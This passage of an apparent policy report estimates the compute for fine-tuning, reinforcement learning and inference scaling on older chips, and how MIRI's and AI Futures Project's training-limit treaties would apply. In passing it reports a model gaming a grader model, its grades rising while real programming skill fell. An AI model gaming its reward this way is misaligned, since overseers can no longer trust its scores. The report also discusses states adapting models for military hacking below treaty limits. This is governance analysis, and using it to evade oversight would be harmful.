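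These measurements give a realistic fine-tuning time for a 12 nm chip. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. At 40 trillion operations per second, one V100 would take about 12 days if it had enough memory, and a sixteen-chip server would take 18 hours. In practice, training programs save memory by discarding most intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. This raises the factor from 6 to 8 and the server's time to about a day. The remaining estimates in this section include this recalculation.

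Full fine-tuning of a mixture-of-experts model takes far more memory than the amount of arithmetic would suggest, because it stores 16 bytes for every parameter, including those inactive for a given token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need 25.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 800 V100s. The arithmetic for 100 million tokens would take those 800 chips only about 20 minutes at the same speed.

### LoRA and QLoRA

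Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A layer normally multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA replaces W with:

- W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W has N rows and N columns, then B has N rows and r columns, and A has r rows and N columns. The rank r is much smaller than N, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as it did before. Training then changes only A and B, together called an adapter.

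If N = 8,192, W has 67 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 2 × 8,192 × 16, or about 262,000, which is 0.4% as many. Adapters of that rank for every large matrix in Llama 3 70B total about 207 million parameters. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, cut trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and training memory by a factor of three.

LoRA saves less arithmetic than memory. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations needed to process one token with one N × N weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning takes three rounds of N² multiplications and additions: one to calculate the output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to find the gradient of W. LoRA skips the last round and adds only 6Nr for an adapter of rank r. Its total is 2N² + 6Nr, slightly more than two thirds of the 3N² for full fine-tuning.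 If the program also recalculates intermediate results, the saving shrinks from about a third to about a quarter.

QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores the frozen weights in four bits instead of 16. It uses 16 values, the most that four bits can represent, spaced to match the bell-shaped distribution of a model's weights so each value gets used about equally often. Every block of 64 weights shares a scaling number, and QLoRA compresses those numbers too. The chip still calculates in 16 bits, as it can in four-bit inference. Training passes errors backwards through the four-bit weights but changes only the 16-bit adapters.

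| Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 140 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Gradients, precise copy and Adam's averages | 980 GB | – | – |
| Adapters, with the same extras | – | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Total | 1,120 GB | 143 GB | 38 GB |

Intermediate results need additional memory, about 5 gigabytes for a single 4,096-token example by Rajbhandari and colleagues' formula. A QLoRA job of this size would therefore fit on two V100s, which could process 100 million tokens in about six days. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. They estimate that ordinary fine-tuning would need more than 780 gigabytes.

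Small adapters also reduce the traffic between machines. When several servers train one model on different batches, they must combine their gradients after every step. With the standard method that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* describes, each of eight servers would send and receive 245 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. This takes 20 seconds over a 100-gigabit network link, while a sixteen-V100 server needs only about 7 seconds of arithmetic for a batch of 8,192 tokens. With rank-16 adapters, the exchange takes less than a tenth of a second. A state with old servers and ordinary networking could therefore link several servers for LoRA, but would lose most of the benefit of linking them for full fine-tuning.

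The finished adapter file is about 0.4 gigabytes. Thinking Machines points out that one inference server can keep many adapters in memory and use them at the same time. An armed force could run a single copy of a large model with separate adapters for translation, logistics and signals work.

### How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, trying adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) every time. On small and medium-sized datasets, the two methods learned equally well as long as the adapters covered all the layers. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with as many trainable parameters. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches and with datasets that exceeded the adapter's capacity.

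The company's figures give a rough way to check whether a dataset is too big for an adapter. A network can store about two bits per parameter, and memorising a typical dataset perfectly takes about one bit per token. A dataset of 100 million tokens therefore needs at most 50 million adapter parameters, a quarter of the number in the rank-16 adapter. A dataset of several billion tokens would need an adapter with a rank well above 100.

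Later results mostly agree, with small differences in favour of full fine-tuning:

- *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) matched the two methods in 72 comparisons. Full fine-tuning equalled or beat LoRA in all of them, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement.
- In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to learn from reflecting on their failures, LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on a mathematics competition with about a third of the memory.
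- *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small model to spot unsafe prompts. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, a difference too small to matter.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also suggests that studies sometimes disagree because of the learning rates they use. LoRA was two points behind at the rates first used, but better rates removed the gap. The best rate is hard to guess in advance. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about 10 times the rate of full fine-tuning, while *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found a median of about 33 times. Searching for the best rate takes longer on slow hardware, where five trial runs would turn a six-day job into a month. An owner could shorten the search by testing the rates on a small part of the data.

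Repeated LoRA updates may make a model forget more than a single update would. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA adds strong new directions to a model's weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not. LoRA generally makes a model forget less of its earlier knowledge than full fine-tuning does, but these directions account for most of the forgetting it does cause, and they can accumulate over successive rounds of training. An army that retrained its model every month could probably avoid this by starting from the original weights each time and training on all the data collected so far.

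### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines inference with training. The model first generates several attempts at each task, which is decoding, so memory bandwidth matters again. Training on the graded attempts then takes a forward and backward pass over all the generated text, so arithmetic speed matters too.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented large example. The scientific journal Nature published a version of the company's paper in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplementary material disclosed the cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The full version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), divides it into three parts, measured in hours on H800 chips:

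- 101,000 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone
- 5,000 hours to produce examples for fine-tuning
- 41,000 hours to train R1 itself

The total of 147,000 hours would cost $294,000 to rent at $2 an hour. It is about 5% of the 2,788,000 hours that DeepSeek used to train the underlying V3 model.

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same memory bandwidth and 16-bit speed. Converting its hours to V100 hours gives two quite different answers:

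| Basis for the conversion | H800 compared with V100 | V100 hours | Time on 1,000 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 3.7 times | 550,000 | 23 days |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 7.9 times | 1.16 million | 48 days |

The bandwidth figure is probably closer, because generating the attempts took most of the time. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. If the average attempt was 8,000 tokens long, learning from them took about 1.3 × 10²² operations, not counting attention. DeepSeek's 512 H800s could do that in about 21 hours at a third of their peak speed, but the run lasted 198 hours. Some of the remaining time must have gone on scoring, communication and waiting, so neither conversion is exact. V100s would lose extra time if DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, because they cannot speed it up the way H800s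 can.

Chips that can only run models could still generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning. A thousand HTX-301 servers, costing $28 million, would generate R1-Zero's 42 billion tokens in about 12 days at the rated speed. It could take roughly twice as long in practice, because servers that finish early would have to wait for the longest attempts, which run to 32,768 tokens and take 27 minutes each. Other chips would then train the model on the attempts and send the updated weights back. LoRA would make this much easier, because only the adapter changes.

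Adapters seem to work especially well for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems even at rank 1, and attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. Each attempt's score provides roughly one bit, however long the attempt is, so R1-Zero's whole run provided about 5.3 million bits, which even a very small adapter can store. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, reports similar results from other groups, including one that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow human preferences.

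A single old server can handle smaller fine-tuning jobs. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt were 1,000 tokens long, one V100 would need about two and a half days to generate them all, running 64 at a time at half the speed its memory bandwidth allows. Training on them with LoRA would take another four and a half days. A server with sixteen V100s could finish both steps in about ten hours.

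Long agent tasks take much more compute to train on, because an attempt that lasts hours still provides only one score. Running ten thousand attempts at the simulated network attack in the British and American test with Kimi K3 would take a thousand HTX-301 servers about a week, not counting the time to train on those attempts.

The scoring can also limit what reinforcement learning is useful for. A computer can check whether a program runs or an exploit works, but not whether an intelligence assessment is sound. Developers often have another model grade such answers. When DeepSeek did this to make its model more helpful, the grades kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell, a problem that faster chips would not have fixed.

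### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Training on unfamiliar hardware is hard, as DeepSeek found with Huawei's Ascend chips. These are not older-node chips, but developers have had much less time to improve software for them than for Nvidia's. After releasing R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek tried to train its successor on Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese regulators. It could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which cites the Financial Times. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) also reports that the failure delayed the model's release.

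In June 2026 a different team had more success with fine-tuning. Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen ran full-parameter post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to a city government statement reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). Split across a thousand chips, the 25.6-terabyte total would be about 26 gigabytes per chip, less than the 32 gigabytes a V100 can hold. The statement shows that a team can fine-tune one of the largest open models without Nvidia's chips. Feng does not give the number of tokens, the time taken or any test scores, so it is hard to judge how efficient the run was or whether it improved the model.

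DeepSeek seems to want Huawei's chips mainly for inference. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its V4.1-Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times describes it as already handling large numbers of real users (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). Other Ascend owners can now use DeepInfer instead of writing their own inference software, but it does not train models.

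Training on Ascend thus matured well after inference did, even though Huawei has thousands of engineers and DeepSeek is one of the world's most capable AI developers. A smaller state with its own 28 nm chip should expect training to lag inference by even longer. V100s avoid most of this difficulty. Ren, Rajbhandari and their colleagues developed their methods on V100s, and the code is free to download, though running it on those chips now requires older versions of Nvidia's software.

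### Fine-tuning jobs from easiest to hardest

The table ranks typical jobs. The V100 times are based on 40 trillion operations per second per chip. The HTX-301 times depend on the assumption that the chip can run the backward pass and reaches half its peak speed, which nobody has shown. Both sets of times are optimistic for mixture-of-experts models, which tend to use a chip's arithmetic less efficiently.

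| Job | On V100s (12 nm) | On HTX-301 servers (28 nm) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a drone's image detector on 10,000 images | 1 chip, under an hour | 1 server, under an hour | Fresh footage |
| QLoRA on the smaller Qwen 3.5, 100 million tokens | 1 chip, 13 hours | 1 server, 17 hours | Collecting the text |
| QLoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model, 9,000 examples | 2 chips, 20 hours | 1 server, 2 days | Writing good examples |
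| Reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model, 320,000 short attempts | 16 chips, 10 hours | 1 server, 8 days | Automatic scoring |
| QLoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model, 100 million tokens | 2 chips, 6 days | 1 server, 16 days | Arithmetic |
| QLoRA on V4-Pro, 100 million tokens | 32 chips, 6 hours | 2 servers, 6 days | Memory and software |
| Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, twice over | 160 chips, 9 days | 100 servers, 19 days | Arithmetic and links |
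| Full fine-tuning of V4-Pro | 800 chips or more | 50 servers or more | Memory and links |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1 | 1,000 chips, 3 to 7 weeks | 1,000 servers, about a month | Everything above |

Most of the likely military jobs are near the top of the table, because armed forces usually have little labelled data on any one subject. The table assumes 500 tokens per example and three training passes through the dataset. Small datasets can be enough. Dettmers and colleagues found that 9,000 good examples produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a larger collection. If an analyst who costs $50 an hour needed ten minutes to write each of 9,000 examples, the set would take 1,500 hours and cost $75,000. Writing the examples would then take far more effort than the day or two of computing.

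Speech recognition is another job of this size. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) adapted a recogniser with 1.5 billion parameters to Swiss German on one modern desktop machine, using television-style subtitles as training text. LoRA took about 56 hours and reached a word error rate of 26.3%. Full fine-tuning took 73 hours, with about twice as much audio, and reached 25.6%. At 16 bytes per parameter, even full fine-tuning needs only about 25 gigabytes for the model, which fits on one V100. An intelligence service could use the same method for a dialect or for noisy military radio if it had enough transcribed recordings.

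The large jobs in the last three rows require machines to work together for days or weeks, and older chips differ most from one another on these jobs. A government could assemble 1,000 used V100s and run established software on them. To do the same with 28 nm chips, it would have to design the hardware for training, write the software and keep 16,000 chips working together. DeepSeek failed at this kind of task in 2025 with better processors.

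## Can running and adapting models replace large training runs?

A state that keeps to a limit on training can still improve its existing models by connecting them to tools, fine-tuning them, or letting them work longer on each problem. These methods could replace a large training run only if their gains are large and do not run out early.

### Gains measured as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements. They took the benchmark score of an improved model and estimated how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match it:

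- Compute-equivalent gain = training compute an ordinary model needs for that score / training compute of the improved model.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much compute, so on these questions, learning to use tools helped more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute.

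| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Writing 100 answers and having a trained checker pick one | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

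Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The estimates are rough because they relied on other researchers' results and ran no experiments of their own. The gains are also narrower than those from more pre-training, which improves a model at almost everything. Giving a model a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests.

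A state cannot add all of these gains to a model from 2026, because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models they release. Anyone who downloads V4-Pro already has most of that benefit.

In more recent data, making up for less training takes more computation at inference than earlier figures implied. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from a MIRI fellowship, compared public test results for models with different amounts of training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations wrote 111,300 tokens in total to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The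 increase in computation may be smaller still, because a model with less training usually has fewer parameters. If it had a third as many, 14 times the tokens would take about five times the arithmetic.

### Three ways to spend more on an answer

Inference-time scaling means using more computation for each answer without changing the model's weights. The simplest way is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it can break the problem into steps and correct its mistakes.

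Another way is to sample many independent answers and choose one. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

- 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of getting a right answer. It needs 229 attempts if the chance is one in a hundred, and about 2,300 if it is one in a thousand. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that this is why each newly solved problem often takes exponentially more computing once the easy ones have been solved.

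A team of agents combines both methods. A program called a scaffold divides the task among copies of the model, passes results between them and has some copies review the work of others. One agent system in Davidson and colleagues' survey cost about 80 times as much per programming problem as generating a single answer.

Sampling several answers helps only if there is a way to tell which one is right. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 problems, giving 500 sets of three. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Having the model judge its own programs gave 376, partly because the judge often failed to return a usable choice. On mathematics problems, which had no tests to run, a majority vote got 182 of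 292 right and a judge got 186.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether extra inference could let a cheaper model match a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows their results for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the strongest of the five overall, with the average cost per task.

| Task | V4.1-Flash, one attempt | V4.1-Flash, best result with extra inference | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
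| Competition mathematics | 77% ($0.05) | 87% ($0.18) | 95% ($0.10) |
| Competition programming | 99% ($0.01) | 99% ($0.03) | 93% ($0.03) |
| Multi-step work in apps | 49% ($0.02) | 51% ($0.02) | 93% ($0.10) |
| Work in a computer terminal | 10% ($0.31) | 10% ($0.36) | 43% ($1.93) |

In programming, the small open model did at least as well as the large one without extra inference. In mathematics, extra inference closed about half the gap but made the small model more expensive to run than the large one. Extra inference barely helped on the agent tasks, where a mistake changes the environment and the model cannot discard the attempt and start again. Yang and colleagues let their agents compare plans but carry out only one, so a state whose agents could practise on copies of the target system might get better results.

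### Where the curve flattens

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured how the score changes with the length of reasoning for a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The test was 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The table's operation counts use the usual rule of 2 × parameters × tokens. The times assume that one 28 nm HTX-301 chip reads the model's 16 gigabytes of four-bit weights for each token at its full memory bandwidth.

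| Reasoning tokens | Operations per answer | Score | Points gained per extra 1,000 tokens | Minimum time on one HTX-301 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 37.8% | – | 5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 46.5% | 4.4 | 10 minutes |
| 6,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 50.2% | 1.9 | 16 minutes |
| 8,000 | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 53.8% | 1.8 | 21 minutes |

The curve bends at about 4,000 tokens, after which each extra thousand tokens adds less than half as much as before. The curve for a second model of the same size has the same bend. Gains per doubling are steadier, at 8.7 points from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and 7.3 from 4,000 to 8,000. A curve like this keeps rising for a long time, but each step up takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

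Hacking tasks follow a similar pattern over a much wider range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. In its simulated attack on a company network, AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens and saw gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

On some tasks, extra tokens stop helping early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Scores in advanced mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well past the standard budget. On a medical benchmark, all the models' scores levelled off within it, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate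 what AI agents*. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

Even in hacking, a better model helps far more than a larger token budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A 59% improvement would have taken GPT-4o to only 2.7. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model's success on a set of hard hacking problems hardly changed when it could use many more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a state with an old model would gain less from running it longer.

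Small models have a similar disadvantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four Qwen 3.5 models up to 50 million tokens each for a puzzle about packing shapes. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, led at every budget. At 500,000 tokens it was already 525 points ahead of a 27-billion-parameter model on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning about 95% of comparisons. The test covered only one puzzle, with five trials per model, but it suggests that the near-tie between large and small Qwen models on Epoch AI's general index may not extend to long agent tasks.

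### Ord's argument and the inference gap

Governing AI by training compute relies on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that inference-time scaling weakens this assumption. Ord developed the argument later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, which treats inference after a model's release separately from inference during its training.

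If developers improve their released models mainly by running them longer, stolen and open weights lose some of their value, because whoever holds them still has to pay for the inference. A model that needs 100 times as much inference per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. Ord makes an exception for anyone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as obtaining information for a chemical or biological weapon, and who could then use a wider range of models. A limit on training compute would also become less reliable, since a model below the limit can match one above it by using more inference per answer.

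In Ord's scenario, large-scale use would be more expensive for a state with older chips, but the state might still qualify for the exception. A hundred slow servers could work on a few dozen hard problems for weeks, though they could not give a whole army a model that reasons for an hour before every reply.

A different worry is that developers could use inference during training, in a loop called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model work on problems for a long time, keeps the best answers, and trains the model to reach them quickly. The improved model then works on harder problems, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way.

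Ruiloba Portilla tested both parts of the argument against public data. Models with more training scored higher at every inference budget, and scores levelled off in every release period. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷, even if scores kept rising at the rate implied by the GPQA figures. Because scores level off, a substitution of that size looks out of reach. However, the data are sparse and cover single answers rather than repeated sampling with selection. They also offer little evidence about the training loop, which companies run in private. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the preconditions for that loop are in place, because the cost of inference is falling quickly.

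Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), goes further and considers the focus on training already out of date. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much less R1 needed. R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning to make better use of long reasoning. Caparelli Piochi also warns that safety tests with a small token budget can miss what a model will do with a large one, and McFadyen and colleagues' results directly support this warning.

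In another ICML paper, *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. These include longer inference, better scaffolds and assets that the developer never had. Armed forces have many such assets, including classified weapons data, undisclosed software flaws and closed practice ranges. Goemans and colleagues consider the potential gains significant but hard to estimate, since outsiders cannot test them.

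They also discuss the objection that the base model still limits what all these additions can achieve. Many of the best-known successes, such as Google's bug-finding agent Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if the most capable systems still depend on frontier models, cheaper improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability. That reply applies well to a state with older chips, because its models only need to be useful enough, even if others have better ones.

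### Can fine-tuning raise the ceiling?

If the base model limits what a system can do, fine-tuning might still raise that limit. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning raises it or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the best-known case for a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can add. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the reinforcement-trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and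 colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 hard problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Later experiments point the same way:

- In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model solved 29 problems after training that it had failed before. The untrained version could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one 19. The developers cancelled a longer training run as a result, though they note that a different recipe might do better.
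- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write an answer but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for a puzzle game, so that no model could have seen it before, and chose a type of problem that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more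 steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved every problem in the test set. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether such skills transfer by having models write programs to simulate bouncing balls. Training helped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but much less with problems that needed a different kind of solution.

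Agents may also gain new abilities, because they can learn to use one search result to plan the next search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning raised the number of these multi-step search problems a model could solve within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100. The gain was small, but the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics. Fine-tuning on expert examples of the same problems lowered the number solved to 73.

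These results can all be correct if, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills a model already has but may add new ones just beyond the edge of its competence. Partial credit is one way to reach that edge. For example, a military developer could reward a model for each stage it completes of a simulated intrusion. Nearly all the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how far the results apply to models with a trillion.

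Pre-training still matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best scores models reach after all their fine-tuning and found that these scores rise steadily with pre-training compute. Distillation is the more dependable way to exceed a base model's limit. Yue and colleagues found that it does add new ways of reasoning, which the model learns from a stronger teacher model. During a freeze on training, a state with a weak model could therefore keep improving it as long as it had access to a stronger one.

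### More tokens on slow chips

Most of these methods require many more tokens, which older chips produce slowly. An HTX-301 server running DeepSeek-R1 at its rated speed would take an hour and three quarters to write one chain of 128,000 tokens. It could write 16 separate answers of 8,000 tokens each in about half an hour, because answers generated in parallel share some of the memory reads. Sampling many answers therefore suits slow hardware better than very long reasoning, provided the owner can pick out the right one.

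Fine-tuning can reduce the number of tokens again, even if it adds no new ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the untrained model needed 16 attempts to reach a 91% success rate on the problems that training had fixed. Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's. If one of these longer answers replaced 16 shorter ones, the owner would save seven eighths of the tokens on every later problem. This saving makes up for the resources used in training sooner on slower chips.

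Reinforcement learning is largely inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from, so there is no sharp line between running a model and training it. A hundred HTX-301 servers, costing $2.8 million, could run R1 to generate about 10 billion tokens of attempts in a month. Training R1 on all of them would take 2.2 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the operations used in its original training, and well below the 10²³ limit that MIRI's proposed agreement would set on further training of an existing model. The state could repeat this every month, but only in fields where it could recognise good answers.

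In a contest, an opponent with an H100 cluster can use the same methods, and its 46-fold cost advantage lets it double its token budget five and a half more times. That is a large advantage in hacking, where every doubling raises the success rate.

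## What would a treaty that limits only training leave out, and what could cover it?

No international agreement yet limits how much computing a country may use to train AI. MIRI and the AI Futures Project have each published a detailed proposal for one. In both, inspectors would track chips as well as training runs, but states could keep running the models they already have.

### The limits in the main texts

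*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, mentioned in earlier sections. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

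| What the limit applies to | Limit | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| AI chips in one place, or working together | 16 H100-equivalents | Owners may keep them only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit |

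DeepSeek used nearly ten times the 10²⁴ limit to pre-train V4-Pro, so the draft would ban new training runs at today's scale. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count as training. The next table applies the limits to jobs from earlier sections.

| Job | FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning V4-Pro on 100 million tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | Free |
| Training R1 on a month of attempts from 100 HTX-301 servers | 2 × 10²¹ | Free |
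| Training V4-Pro on 16 million answers from Claude | 9 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 1.3 × 10²² | Needs approval |

Most military fine-tuning would fall in the free range, and armed forces would have a strong reason to keep it there, because for a larger run a state would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, and American and Chinese officials would have to approve the run in person. Since the limits apply to each run, negotiators would also need to decide whether fine-tuning the same model every month counts as one run or as a separate run each time.

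The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents Plan A, a scenario that the project recommends rather than predicts. The plan is mainly about chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres where each side could audit the other. Companies would keep training models below a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments would raise together.

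The project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a cheating government would use the remaining 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it could, and calculates that this government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Plan A would leave consumer hardware alone at first. Astral Codex Ten says that a device costing less than $40,000, the price it gives for an H100, almost certainly contains no regulated chip. But an HTX-301 server that runs DeepSeek-R1 costs $28,000. The essay also argues that pooling many weak chips is impractical, because the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. That argument applies to training, where the chips have to work together, but not to inference, where each server can handle its own users separately.

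European and American rules have other purposes. For V4-Pro, the EU's one-third guideline on modified models is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 32 times MIRI's limit for existing models. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

US export controls restrict chip sales based on a score, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Under the rule issued in 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China, and chips with high performance for their size can need one at lower scores. An H100 scores 15,840 and an HTX-301 about 59.

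### What a limit on arithmetic misses

Scher and colleagues measure hardware by arithmetic speed because they consider it more important than memory for training. Memory bandwidth usually matters more for generating text, so the same limit allows far more inference on some chips than on others. The next table compares 16 H100s with the largest group of HTX-301 servers that stays within the limit.

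| | 16 H100s | 269 HTX-301 servers |
|---|---|---|
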